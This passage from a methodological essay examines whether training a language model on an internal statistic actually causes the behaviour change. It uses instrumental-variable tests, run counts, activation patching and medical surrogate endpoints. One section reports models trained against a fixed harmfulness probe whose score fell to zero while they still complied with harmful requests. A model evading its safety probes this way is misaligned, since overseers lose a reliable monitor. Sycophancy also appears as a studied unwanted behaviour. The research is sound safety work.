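The experiment compared four versions of the model: one fine-tuned with an extra reward for S, one fine-tuned without it, and two fine-tuned with either the attention components or the MLPs frozen. It measured Y on multiple-choice questions and on an easier task with two arbitrary labels. It tested general knowledge on 240 questions, where guessing would score 0.25.

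| Arm | S | Y, multiple choice | Y, two labels | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.500 | +0.035 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | +0.025 | 0.302 | 0.338 |
| MLPs frozen | 0.482 | +0.005 | 0.275 | 0.342 |
| S rewarded | 1.413 | −0.010 | 0.352 | 0.279 |

He and Hu conclude that increasing the statistic did not produce the behaviour, since S almost reached its maximum while Y stayed near zero on the multiple-choice questions. They also found a plausible reason, which is that the most attended token was a label 58% of the time in the original model but only 26% of the time after training on S. After training, it was otherwise mostly punctuation, formatting or other words in the examples. Attention can differ a great deal between the two prompts without helping the model find the answer.

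The multiple-choice result shows convincingly that a large rise in S needn't raise Y. But on the two-label task, the arm that rewarded S had the highest Y, 0.164 above ordinary fine-tuning. He and Hu use this task only to show that the models could still learn from examples, but someone who had measured only this task might have reported that raising S preserves in-context learning. The frozen arms make that doubtful, because they had almost the same S as ordinary fine-tuning and still scored about 0.1 higher on Y. A random control on attention, repeated over several runs, would help settle the question. Most of the arms had only one run, and none pushed S down.

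The two frozen arms don't test different routes to the same S, because neither was trained to raise S. He and Hu also trained models to keep their original attention patterns, which preserved general knowledge. This isn't good evidence that those patterns matter, because ordinary fine-tuning had barely changed S, and anchoring only the output layer also preserved general knowledge.

### The ratio test

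For each arm $i$, let $\Delta S_i$ and $\Delta Y_i$ be the differences in S and Y from the baseline arm. If training changes behaviour only through S, and the effect is linear, then $\Delta Y_i = c\,\Delta S_i$, and the ratio $\Delta Y_i/\Delta S_i$ is the same for every arm. A side effect $b_i$ on behaviour adds $b_i/\Delta S_i$ to the ratio. Different routes to the same S will usually have different side effects, so their ratios will differ.

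Economists use the same reasoning with *instrumental variables*. An instrument changes a treatment and must affect the outcome only through that treatment, a requirement called the *exclusion restriction*. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known study that used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. In a training experiment, the instrument is the researcher's choice of arm, the treatment is S, and shared weights are the obvious way this restriction could fail.

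With one instrument, variances and covariances can't reveal whether exclusion holds. Delbianco (2026), in *Testing the Exclusion Restriction with a Single Instrument*, offers a test that uses finer features of the data, but it needs a hidden common cause that isn't normally distributed, and it was uninformative on the real wage data he tried. It would hardly be more informative on a handful of training runs. Several instruments allow a simpler check, called an *over-identification test*. Each instrument gives its own estimate of the effect, and if all of them are valid, the estimates should differ only by sampling error (*Instrumental Variables*, 2014). The test's degrees of freedom equal the number of instruments beyond the minimum needed (*Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, 2022), so four arms that move one S allow three independent comparisons.

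The following numbers are invented. S and Y are changes from the baseline arm, with S in standard deviations of the probe's score and Y in percentage points. Cases A and B are two possible results of the same experiment.

| Arm | Change in S | Change in Y, case A | Change in Y, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probe | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| S up, layers 1–20 | +2 | +7 | +7 |
| S down, layers 1–20 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
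| S up, layers 1–10 | +1 | +5 | +7 |
| S up, layers 11–20 | +1 | +5 | +3 |

Dividing Y by S directly gives 3.5 for the S-up arm and 0.5 for the S-down arm, so exclusion fails. The random-probe arm suggests why. It has no ratio, because S didn't move, but accuracy rose by 3 points anyway. If every arm got those 3 points from the extra training pressure, subtracting them leaves

$$\frac{7-3}{2} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-1-3}{-2} = 2.$$

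The corrected ratios now agree, but they would also agree if S were a by-product and the side effects of training reversed with it. The arms that train different layers distinguish the two cases. In case A, both arms give a ratio of 2, as expected if S causes the benefit. In case B, the ratios are 4 and 0. Raising S through layers 11–20 did not improve accuracy beyond the general gain, so the benefit probably came from some other change in layers 1–10. S could still have an effect in case B, but only if a harmful side effect in the later layers cancelled it.

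The subtraction assumes that the general gain is the same in every arm. Training ten layers might produce a smaller general gain than training twenty, so a stricter design has a separate random-probe arm for each set of layers.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

Unequal ratios don't always mean that the intervention affected behaviour other than through S. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) lists four assumptions, and the failure of any of them could explain unequal ratios. One is exclusion, which rules out effects that bypass S. The others are that the effect is the same for every unit, that it is linear, and that the instrument isn't related to other causes of the outcome. The researcher meets the last assumption by assigning the arms herself, provided she doesn't then choose checkpoints by their accuracy. She doesn't need linearity if she compares arms that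 reach the same S, as the two arms with different layers do in the example.

Differences between units are harder to handle. In economics, two valid instruments can give different estimates because they affect different groups of people. Similarly, one set of layers might raise S mainly on easy problems and another mainly on hard ones, where a higher S has a different effect. Comparing the arms on problems where S rose by similar amounts would help.

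Equal ratios can mislead as well, particularly when S combines several quantities. Tsao and colleagues analyse this case, which is an instrumental-variable version of the cholesterol example. Let the components be $A_1, \dots, A_k$, with

$$S = \sum_j \alpha_j A_j, \qquad Y = \sum_j \beta_j A_j.$$

An arm that changes each component by $\delta_j$ gives the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta S} = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j\delta_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j\delta_j}.$$

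The ratio is the same in every arm if every $\beta_j$ is the same multiple of $\alpha_j$, so that a change in S has the same effect whichever component produces it. But the ratio is also the same if all the arms change the components in the same proportions.

Suppose S is average certainty over two equally common kinds of token, those that choose an arithmetic operation ($A_1$) and boilerplate ($A_2$), but only the first kind affects accuracy, with $Y = 4A_1$. An arm that raises both $A_1$ and $A_2$ by 1 raises S by 1 and Y by 4. An arm that raises both by 2 has the same ratio of change in Y to change in S, so the test passes. An arm that raised only $A_2$ would have a ratio of 0, showing that the effect on Y depends on which tokens change. Changing the seed or the strength of the same training may therefore add little to the test, because it is likely to change $A_1$ and $A_2$ in much the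 same proportion.

The test also has little power when an arm hardly moves S, because a small error in $\Delta S$ then causes a large error in the ratio. Tsao and colleagues simulated the Sargan test, a standard over-identification test, with two instruments and 1,000 observations. The test detected violations well when both instruments were strongly correlated with the treatment. When either was weak, it rarely detected them at the 1% significance level. They suggest using strong instruments and a lenient significance level, and they simulated a level of 50%. Half of all valid experiments would fail at that level, so failing is very weak evidence of a violation, although passing is more reassuring than at a stricter level.

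### Measuring S and Y independently

Each ratio depends on $\Delta S$, so the researcher needs to know that S still measures the same property after training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a case where it didn't. Models were fine-tuned to lower the score of a fixed probe for harmfulness. The probe penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and new probes fitted after training could still detect harmfulness. A ratio based on the fixed probe would have combined a large change in S with little change in Y, suggesting that the model's representation of harmfulness doesn't affect its behaviour. The experiment was a poor test of that claim because it changed the score without removing the representation.

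Probes can go out of date even if nobody trains against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the original model fell in performance from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model underwent reinforcement learning on a coding reward, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the first probe's drop therefore came from a growing mismatch with the model, although the study doesn't separate a change in the direction of the information from a loss of information.

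Refitting a probe requires labelled examples and a pass through the trained model, but no further training of the model. It shows whether the property is still readable, but not how far the property moved, because a new probe has its own scale and an AUROC measures how well the probe separates two groups rather than where either group lies. To measure $\Delta S$, the researcher can use probes that she fitted before training and kept out of the loss. These should differ from the training probe in more than their random seed. For example, Yeung and Ramaswamy's second direction also predicted correctness but was almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine of only 0.038. If the training probe's score rises and the others' scores don't, training has probably changed the score without changing the property. The held-out probes can also become inaccurate during training, so she should check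 that they still rank labelled examples correctly.

The examples used to measure S must also be separate from those used in training. In their first run, He and Hu used the same prompt pairs for both. They noticed the overlap at step 1,960, when S had already passed 1.37, and started again with separate pairs. S still approached its maximum, but more slowly. In the final model, S averaged 1.396 across layers 20–28, so the change extended well beyond the layers that the reward targeted. For layers 12–20, they report 1.418, which is slightly above the mathematical maximum, so at least one of these figures contains a numerical error.

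The behavioural measure Y is easiest to trust when answers can be checked against a ground truth, as in arithmetic. If a language model grades the answers instead, an arm can score higher because of its style, and the arms may differ in style for reasons unrelated to the internal statistic S.

### Counting runs, not prompts

A researcher who tests two models on 10,000 problems can be very sure that their accuracies differ, but with only one training run in each arm, a different seed might reverse the result. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and the checkpoints within it as repeated measurements, and any comparison between arms should do the same.

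If an arm has $R$ runs, each tested on its own $N$ problems, the variance of its average accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{RN},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $p$ is the accuracy. With one run, a $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 3 points, an accuracy of 50% and 500 problems, the standard error is 3.7 points. Testing on 10,000 problems only reduces it to 3.0.

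Variation between runs can be larger than that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points among three seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, larger than the effect of any change in data or method it tested. Based on that range, the standard deviation is probably about 4.5 points. The figure comes from one configuration, but checking it took only one additional training run.

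In case B of the invented example, the two arms with different layers differed by 4 points. With a standard deviation of 3 and five runs per arm, the standard error of that difference is 1.9, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. The researcher would need about ten runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference, or more than 20 if the standard deviation were 4.5. Random controls may need more runs than the other arms, because the control itself varies from run to run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used eight runs per checkpoint for random rewards and four for accurate ones.

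Runs have to differ in something random. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These estimates are rough because each group had five models, but they suggest that changing the data order alone may produce enough variation. This is useful in fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same weights.

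Using the same seeds in every arm can also make comparisons more precise. In the GPT-2 study, the seed with the largest shift under amplification also had the largest shift under attenuation. The shifts under amplification ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, but the ratio of each seed's amplification shift to its attenuation shift stayed between 1.62 and 1.74. Some runs seem to respond more strongly in general, and taking the ratio within each seed removes much of that variation.

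Several of these tests depend on finding no difference, for example between the baseline and random-probe arms. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, since there may have been too few runs to detect a difference. The researcher should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 2 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Choosing the margin afterwards would let her fit it to the result. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval extends 4.4 points either side of the estimate, so she could never claim equivalence. She would need nearly 50 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of claiming it when the arms are truly equal.

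### Averages that hide opposite effects

An effect that is reliable on average can still hold for only some inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives two examples. In one, a feature seemed important for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, but it was involved only when the names came in a particular order. In the other, steering a model's answers about gun rights had a smoothly increasing effect on average, but a significant fraction of the answers moved the opposite way.

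The same thing could happen when training raises S. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points on 70% of problems and falls by 10 on the rest, for an average gain of 4 points. Every arm that raises S by 1 could produce that same average, so S would pass the ratio test even though raising it lowers accuracy on 30% of problems. S would then be a cause, but its effect would differ between problems, and the ratio would give only the average.

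The note recommends reporting the variance across examples as well as the average, and measuring how much of that variance a suspected factor explains. It also warns that trying many factors until one fits is a form of p-hacking. Variance alone is hard to interpret in a training experiment, because a problem's result also changes from run to run by chance. One solution is to split the runs into two halves, identify the problems that got worse in one half, and check whether they also got worse in the other. This needs no extra training, but it needs several sampled answers to each problem and can't show why those problems got worse.

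### What the tests cost

The full design has ten arms. They are the baseline, S up, S down, a random probe, two arms that raise S through different layers, a random-probe control for each of those, one arm that holds S fixed, and one that holds a random probe's score fixed. Ten runs per arm makes 100 training runs, not counting any extra runs for equivalence tests. This may be feasible for a model with half a billion parameters and short training, but not for a frontier model.

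She can avoid unnecessary training runs by choosing the order well. Checking held-out and refitted probes should come first, because it requires no new models and may show that S no longer measures what it did, in which case the remaining arms would be wasted. The random-probe arm should come next, because it alone can show that the gain has nothing to do with the property the probe detects. If the claim survives, the arms that raise S through different layers are more informative than the S-down arm, which can give the predicted result merely because S and the behaviour depend on shared weights. Holding S fixed tests only whether the improvement needs a change in S, so it can wait until she knows that S changes during ordinary training.

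## How much of the change in behaviour passes through the statistic?

The sixth premise is that, in a particular training run, the change in Y passed through the change in S. A researcher can test this with only the original and trained models, by copying activations from one into the other. This needs no further training, so it takes much less compute than comparing ten arms.

### Four runs and three effects

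The patching experiments described earlier copied activations between two runs of one model on different prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this usual method from cross-model patching, in which the prompt stays the same and the activation comes from another model.

As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a chosen variable and a part that doesn't. Write $Y_{ab}$ for the accuracy of network $a$ when S has the value it takes in network $b$, with 0 for the original and 1 for the trained model. Then

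$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y_{11} - Y_{00},\\
\text{indirect} &= Y_{01} - Y_{00},\\
\text{direct} &= Y_{10} - Y_{00},\\
\text{interaction} &= Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00},
\end{aligned}$$

and the last three add up to the first.

To get $Y_{10}$, the researcher restores S in the trained model. If S is the raw score of a linear probe, she can use the edit given earlier to set each prompt's score to its original value. Setting every prompt to the original average would also erase the differences between prompts.

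The table gives invented results for two experiments.

| Network | Value of S | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 40% | 40% |
| Original | Trained | 44% | 41% |
| Trained | Original | 68% | 42% |
| Trained | Trained | 70% | 70% |

In example 1, the total effect is 30 points, the indirect effect 4, the direct effect 28 and the interaction −2. Most of the improvement would have happened without the change in S. The share that passes through S depends on which model is used to measure it, since the new value of S adds 4 points to the original model but only 2 to the trained one.

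In example 2, the indirect effect is 1 point, the direct effect 2 and the interaction 27, so the change in S helps mainly in combination with the other changes that training made. A researcher needs both patches to see this. If she only put the trained value of S into the original model, accuracy would rise by 1 point and she would conclude that S hardly matters. If she only restored the original value of S in the trained model, accuracy would fall by 28 points and she would credit S with almost all of the improvement.

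Medical researchers can't observe the third row directly, because nobody can give a patient a drug while keeping her blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug. They have to estimate that outcome from assumptions, whereas a researcher working with a network can run that condition and observe the outcome.

She still needs enough problems to distinguish the interaction from noise. Suppose putting the trained S into the original model corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 and makes 20 correct answers wrong. The gain is 4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. The interaction is a difference between two such changes, so its standard error would be about 1.3 points if they were independent. An interaction of −2 points might therefore be noise.

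### The same text in both models

A probe at the last token of a problem compares both models on the same text, so any difference in S must come from the weights. Once the models start generating, their texts diverge, and a difference in S may reflect only the different words. Researchers can avoid this by running one fixed text through both models instead of letting each generate its own.

The Countdown study showed how the change in an average score divides into changes in what the model writes and in how it represents a given text. The change in accuracy can be divided similarly by having each model answer from the other's reasoning. Suppose the original model is right 40% of the time after its own reasoning and the trained model 70% after its own. If the original reaches 66% after the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model only 43% after the original's, then most of the improvement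 comes from the written reasoning. A change in S at the answering step could account for only a few of the 30 points.

But S may have helped to produce the better reasoning, and fixing the text excludes that effect. To include it, the researcher patches S at the end of the problem and lets the model write freely from there. Comparing the two results shows how much of the effect of S depends on changing what the model writes.

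### Patching between real models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at an unrelated task. The task was to read a list of what seven boxes contained and say what was in one of them. The original model was right 66% of the time, and two versions trained on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

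The researchers had already identified some attention heads that pass on the position of the right object and others that use the position to fetch the object itself. Copying the fetching heads' outputs from a trained model into the original model raised the original's accuracy to the trained model's level. Copying the position heads' outputs also helped substantially. These gains overlap because the position heads feed the fetching heads, so the indirect effects of different components can add up to more than the total effect.

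The fetching heads attend directly to the answer, so their outputs benefit from any improvement earlier in the network. *Weight Patching* points out that activation patching finds where information takes effect while the model runs, which may not be where training changed the weights.

Others have since swapped larger parts of a model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) exchanged a whole layer's activations between a base model and a version trained on human preferences, while both read the same text. It measured the effect on

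$$\log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the response people preferred and $y^-$ the one they didn't. This tests a layer's thousands of activations together, so even a large effect wouldn't show that any particular statistic computed from them was responsible.

The experiment closest to this question is by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers partly as positions on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Todd and colleagues trained the model to place the numbers more exactly on these circles at layer 18, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

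Little of the improvement in accuracy came from the better circles. Copying the trained model's positions on the circles into the base model, prompt by prompt, raised accuracy only to 37.3%, an indirect effect of 1 point out of 37. A random set of directions of the same size had as little effect. The result was similar on a second task, predicting where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Training on the model's internal count of characters reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the improved count into the base model reduced it only to 12.9.

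The improvement on months must have involved directions at layer 18 other than those of the circles, or other token positions. Incompatible activations don't explain it, because copying the 16 directions that had changed most between the two models recovered most of the improvement. The later layers can't have learned to use the circles better, since a loss computed at layer 18 sends them no gradient.

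Those other changes may have worked alone, as in example 1, or only in combination with the better circles, as in example 2. Restoring the original circles in the trained model would distinguish these cases, which copying from the trained model into the base model can't do. If accuracy stayed near 73%, the better circles would be unnecessary, and if it fell to around 40%, they would be essential.

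In the line-break task, removing the three directions that held the character count sharply increased the base model's errors, while removing three random directions had little effect. The model therefore seems to use the count, but improving the count accounts for only about a tenth of the gain from training. A statistic can affect behaviour without accounting for most of a particular change in it.

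Todd and colleagues describe their training results as a functional validation of the earlier accounts of these representations. The results show that the accounts supplied useful training targets, but they are weaker evidence that the model improved because its representations came to match those accounts. Todd and colleagues conclude that training helped in ways that went beyond the representations it targeted.

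### A stronger signal or a stronger response?

Training can increase a statistic's contribution by changing its value or by making later layers more sensitive to it. Let $y$ be the log-odds of the behaviour, and suppose that near the model's usual activations

$$y = gS + \tau.$$

The gain $g$ is the effect of one unit of S, and the threshold $\tau$ covers everything else. If training changes all three, then

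$$\Delta y = g_0\,\Delta S + S_0\,\Delta g + \Delta g\,\Delta S + \Delta\tau.$$

The first term is the change in signal times the old gain, the second is the change in gain times the old signal, and the third is the product of the two changes. If S rises from 1 to 2, $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and $\tau$ stays the same, then $y$ rises by 1.1. The change in signal contributes 0.5, the change in gain 0.3 and the product 0.3.

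These terms match the four runs. Putting the trained S into the original model measures $g_0\,\Delta S$, the indirect effect. Restoring the original S in the trained model leaves $S_0\,\Delta g + \Delta\tau$, the direct effect. The interaction is $\Delta g\,\Delta S$. Part of the "direct" effect can therefore come from the trained model responding more strongly to the original value of S.

The division between the gain and threshold terms depends on where zero falls on the scale of S. Adding 10 to every value of S adds $10\,\Delta g$ to the gain term and subtracts the same amount from the threshold term. Probe scores rarely have a natural zero, so the researcher should report the two terms together. Shifting the scale doesn't change the signal and product terms.

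She measures the gain itself by adding the same fixed amount to S in both models and comparing how much $y$ changes. In example 1, the same change in S raised accuracy by 4 points in the original model and 2 in the trained one, so the gain seems to have fallen. Measuring in percentage points slightly exaggerates the fall, because a given change in log-odds moves accuracy less at 70% than at 40%. If the gain in log-odds had not changed, S would have added about 3.5 points to the trained model's accuracy.

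Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied these possibilities for two unwanted behaviours, repeating text and agreeing with a user's mistaken views. They represented each behaviour by a small subspace of the activations and used the same formula with several dimensions,

$$y = \beta\cdot z + \tau,$$

where $z$ is a response's position in the subspace. Training might move the subspace, change the positions within it, or change $\beta$ and $\tau$.

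Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to increase or reduce each behaviour, using fine-tuning on example answers or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They then measured how much each behaviour's subspace after training overlapped with the original, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the model's internal representation of a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing one.

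DPO hardly changed the behaviours, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. Agreement scores were 0.646 after fine-tuning the model to agree more with users and 0.330 after fine-tuning it to agree less, but 0.474 and 0.436 after DPO with the same aims. For repetition, DPO produced slightly more repeated text when the aim was to reduce it (0.434) than when the aim was to increase it (0.403). The subspace may have stayed in place because behaviour changed so little. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints at which both methods had changed behaviour equally.

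Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's effects on position and gain were also usually modest, and that their measures don't add up to the total change in behaviour. There is a further problem with the measure of gain. When they steer along the subspace, they enlarge whatever component the model already has there, so $z$ becomes $(1+\alpha)z$. The effect of a small increase in $\alpha$ is then

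$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\big[\beta\cdot(1+\alpha)z + \tau\big] = \beta\cdot z,$$

which is the signal multiplied by the gain. If training doubled $z$ and left $\beta$ alone, this measure would double. Adding a fixed vector would avoid the problem.

Better evidence for a change in response comes from Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, who gave identical German texts to base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity $d'$ by 0.34 on average. ($d'$ is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations.)

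Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints in the two model families that had a saved checkpoint from each stage of training. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the positions after the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping those at the text's own positions did not. Most of the change seems to be in how the models used the text when answering rather than in how they represented it, although in one family the text's own activations contributed in earlier layers. Laubrock also combined layers from different checkpoints and traced the change to weights in the early layers, so a change in response doesn't have to begin near the output.

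Post-training had the opposite effect when models were asked whether a negated statement was true. Probes could identify true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this failure. If S had been the accuracy of such a probe, it would have barely changed while the behaviour improved.

Finding the same signal in two places doesn't show that the model depends on it equally in both. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after written reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how much the answer's probability fell. Of the cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median causal effect, barely more than the 50% expected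 if the two were unrelated.

### Compensation and incomplete restoration

Restoring S doesn't restore everything that S was supposed to measure. Suppose a model represents a property along two directions, $a$ and $b$, training raises each from 0 to 1, and the output is $y = a + b$. If the probe reads only $a$, restoring its score to 0 removes 1 of the 2 points gained in $y$, even though the property produced both. The researcher can repeat the test with other probes for the same property and with larger sets of directions. But larger sets tend to carry more of the effect even when they are unrelated to the property, so she needs to compare them with random sets of the same size.

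If the statistic S isn't linear, there may be no obvious way to restore its original value. For example, He and Hu rewarded average attention distance, and very different attention patterns can give the same average. An experimenter can try several ways of restoring the original value and report the range of results, or copy the original model's full attention pattern, though this tests more than S.

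Later layers may also compensate for the edit. Let $y = \max(S, B)$, where $B$ is a backup that carries the same information as $S$, and suppose training raises both from 0 to 1. Resetting $S$ to 0 in the trained model changes nothing, because $B$ is still 1, but putting the trained $S$ into the original model produces the whole improvement. The indirect and direct effects are both 1, and the interaction is −1. A negative interaction is therefore a reason to look for a backup, though a ceiling on accuracy could also make the interaction negative.

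Later layers can also undo the researcher's intervention. If she restores S to its original value at layer 20, layer 21 may recompute the trained value from other token positions. She can check by measuring the property again in later layers. If the trained value has returned, she should hold the property at its original value there too and see whether accuracy falls.

Training may also have adapted the later layers to the new activations. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests for such a dependence by replacing the late layers of a base model with trained ones, first when they receive the base model's activations and then when they receive the trained model's. With $L$ for the late layers and $E$ for the activations they receive, the comparison is

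$$\big[Y(L_1,E_1)-Y(L_0,E_1)\big] - \big[Y(L_1,E_0)-Y(L_0,E_0)\big].$$

This is the same interaction as before, but between the late layers and all of their input instead of between the network and S. If the interaction is large, the effect of the new late layers depends on the activations that the earlier layers produce after training.

The same paper warns that patching can activate pathways that are normally dormant. Mixing two models makes unnatural states like those Grant and colleagues described more likely, because the patched network combines one model's value of S with the other's values of everything else. One control is to train a second copy in the same way with a different seed and patch its S into the first. Accuracy should hardly change because both copies had the same training, so any fall estimates the damage from mixing models.

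### When the statistic belongs to the output

Token certainty can't be restored without changing the output, because any choice of probabilities that restores the entropy also sets the behaviour directly. The same entropy can go with different accuracies, as the example of "12" and "15" showed, so $Y_{10}$ has no single value.

Certainty can affect behaviour only through which token the model samples. An ordinary language model doesn't take its own output probabilities as input. It computes each token from the tokens chosen so far and the activations it computed from them. If the researcher fixes the text, certainty at one step therefore can't affect any later step.

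The most informative way to patch certainty is therefore to adjust the sampling temperature so that each step has its original entropy, because this keeps the trained model's ranking of tokens unchanged. If the trained model keeps its advantage when sampled this way, the improvement must come from changes in which tokens it ranks highest or in the activations behind them. If the advantage disappears, sharper sampling was necessary for it, though the same sharpening might not have helped the original model, which may have ranked the wrong answers first.

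## Is it control if the behaviour moves but the statistic is not the cause?

When Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to place numbers more exactly on circles, its accuracy on questions about months doubled. But copying the improved circles into the base model raised that accuracy by only one point. A developer who only wanted better accuracy on those questions would have got it, whether or not the circles were the cause.

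### The practical case and the case against it

Let λ be the strength of the training pressure on S. The mediation claim is about $E[Y\mid do(S=s)]$, and the practical claim is about $E[Y\mid do(\lambda)]$. The developer sets λ, so she can estimate the second quantity directly by comparing models trained at different values, with several runs at each. She needs no assumptions about shared weights, because whatever they contribute is part of the effect she wants to measure. Of the seven premises, she needs the third, that Y moved, and the seventh, that the relation holds on other inputs, in other runs and under stronger optimisation. She also needs the fourth if she credits the gain to S rather than to extra training.

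The case against calling this control is that it can fail without warning when the training changes. In case B of the invented experiment with different layers, raising S through all of layers 1–20 added 4 points beyond the general gain. A developer could repeat that run ten times and get the same result. If a colleague later froze layers 1–10 to save memory, S would still rise but the 4 points would disappear. With the same layers frozen in case A, where S causes the benefit, accuracy would still rise in proportion to S.

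A real mediator gives only limited protection, though, because its effect can run out, as it did for the quiz assistant. Knowing the mechanism tells a developer which changes are likely to be dangerous, but she still has to test them. The practical case is therefore right about what counts as control, provided that the tests cover the conditions in which she will use it. Dependable control has five requirements:

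1. Pushing S up and pushing it down move Y in opposite directions. Someone who only ever wants less of a behaviour may not need the reverse, but it helps to rule out a general effect of training.
2. Other behaviours change little compared with Y, on measures chosen beforehand.
3. The effect carries over to inputs unlike those used in training.
4. It survives stronger optimisation. The certainty rewards in the programming study failed here, since accuracy levelled off or fell as training went on.
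5. It survives later training for other purposes.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a long record of acting on measures that stand in for what they care about. A trial may measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, because waiting for strokes or deaths would take years. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal evaluation of surrogates to a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice. His criteria, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists them, concern a treatment Z, a surrogate S and a true outcome Y:

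1. Z affects Y.
2. Z affects S.
3. Y depends on S.
4. Once S is known, Z gives no further information about Y, so that $P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)$.

To apply them to training, let Z be 1 for a model trained to raise S and 0 for one that wasn't. The fourth criterion then looks much like the sixth premise, that the change in Y passed through S. But as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and conditioning on a surrogate isn't the same as controlling it experimentally. A small example makes the gap plain. Let U be how easy a problem is, and suppose

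$$S = Z + U, \qquad Y = bZ + U.$$

S doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so setting S by hand would change nothing. Since $U = S - Z$, however,

$$Y = S + (b-1)Z.$$

If b is 1, then Y equals S, and Z adds no information about Y once S is known. The statistic then meets all four criteria even though it has no effect.

If b is −0.5, training raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 0.5, although problems with a higher S still have a higher Y in both models. This is the *surrogate paradox*, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a situation where a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though the two are positively associated. It can also happen when S does cause Y, if the treatment worsens Y enough by another route.

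The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress these beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave one of three drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats had decreased to receive either the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. That is 2.5 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

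CAST randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drug had already suppressed, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the result. The trial doesn't show that irregular beats are harmless, because the drugs may have prevented some deaths by suppressing them and caused more in another way. It does refute the inference from "the drug suppresses the beats" to "the drug saves lives". Concluding that a training run changes behaviour as intended because it moves S is the same kind of inference. The trial's result also has a limited scope, and a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors extended the warning to heart conditions that the trial never covered.

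Statisticians accept that a surrogate can be useful without being a proven mediator. Weir and Taylor distinguish two approaches. In the *causal effects* approach, researchers combine the treatment's effect on S with the effect of S on Y, so they need to know how S affects Y. In the *causal association* approach, they collect many trials and test how well a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on Y. They measure this with $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, the share of the variation in effects on Y that effects on S account for. This differs from the association between S and Y among individual patients, which was positive before CAST and led to the wrong prediction.

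A developer could use the second approach with past training runs. Each procedure that moved S would count as a trial, with its own $\Delta S$ and $\Delta Y$. Suppose the fitted line is $\Delta Y = 2\,\Delta S$, and predictions of $\Delta Y$ for a new procedure are accurate to within 3 points. Then she can expect a benefit only if the procedure raises S by more than 1.5. Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. This is a rigorous form of the practical case, since it makes no claim about mediation. It requires many procedures that differ in substance, and the new one has to resemble them.

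### Probes as rewards against false claims

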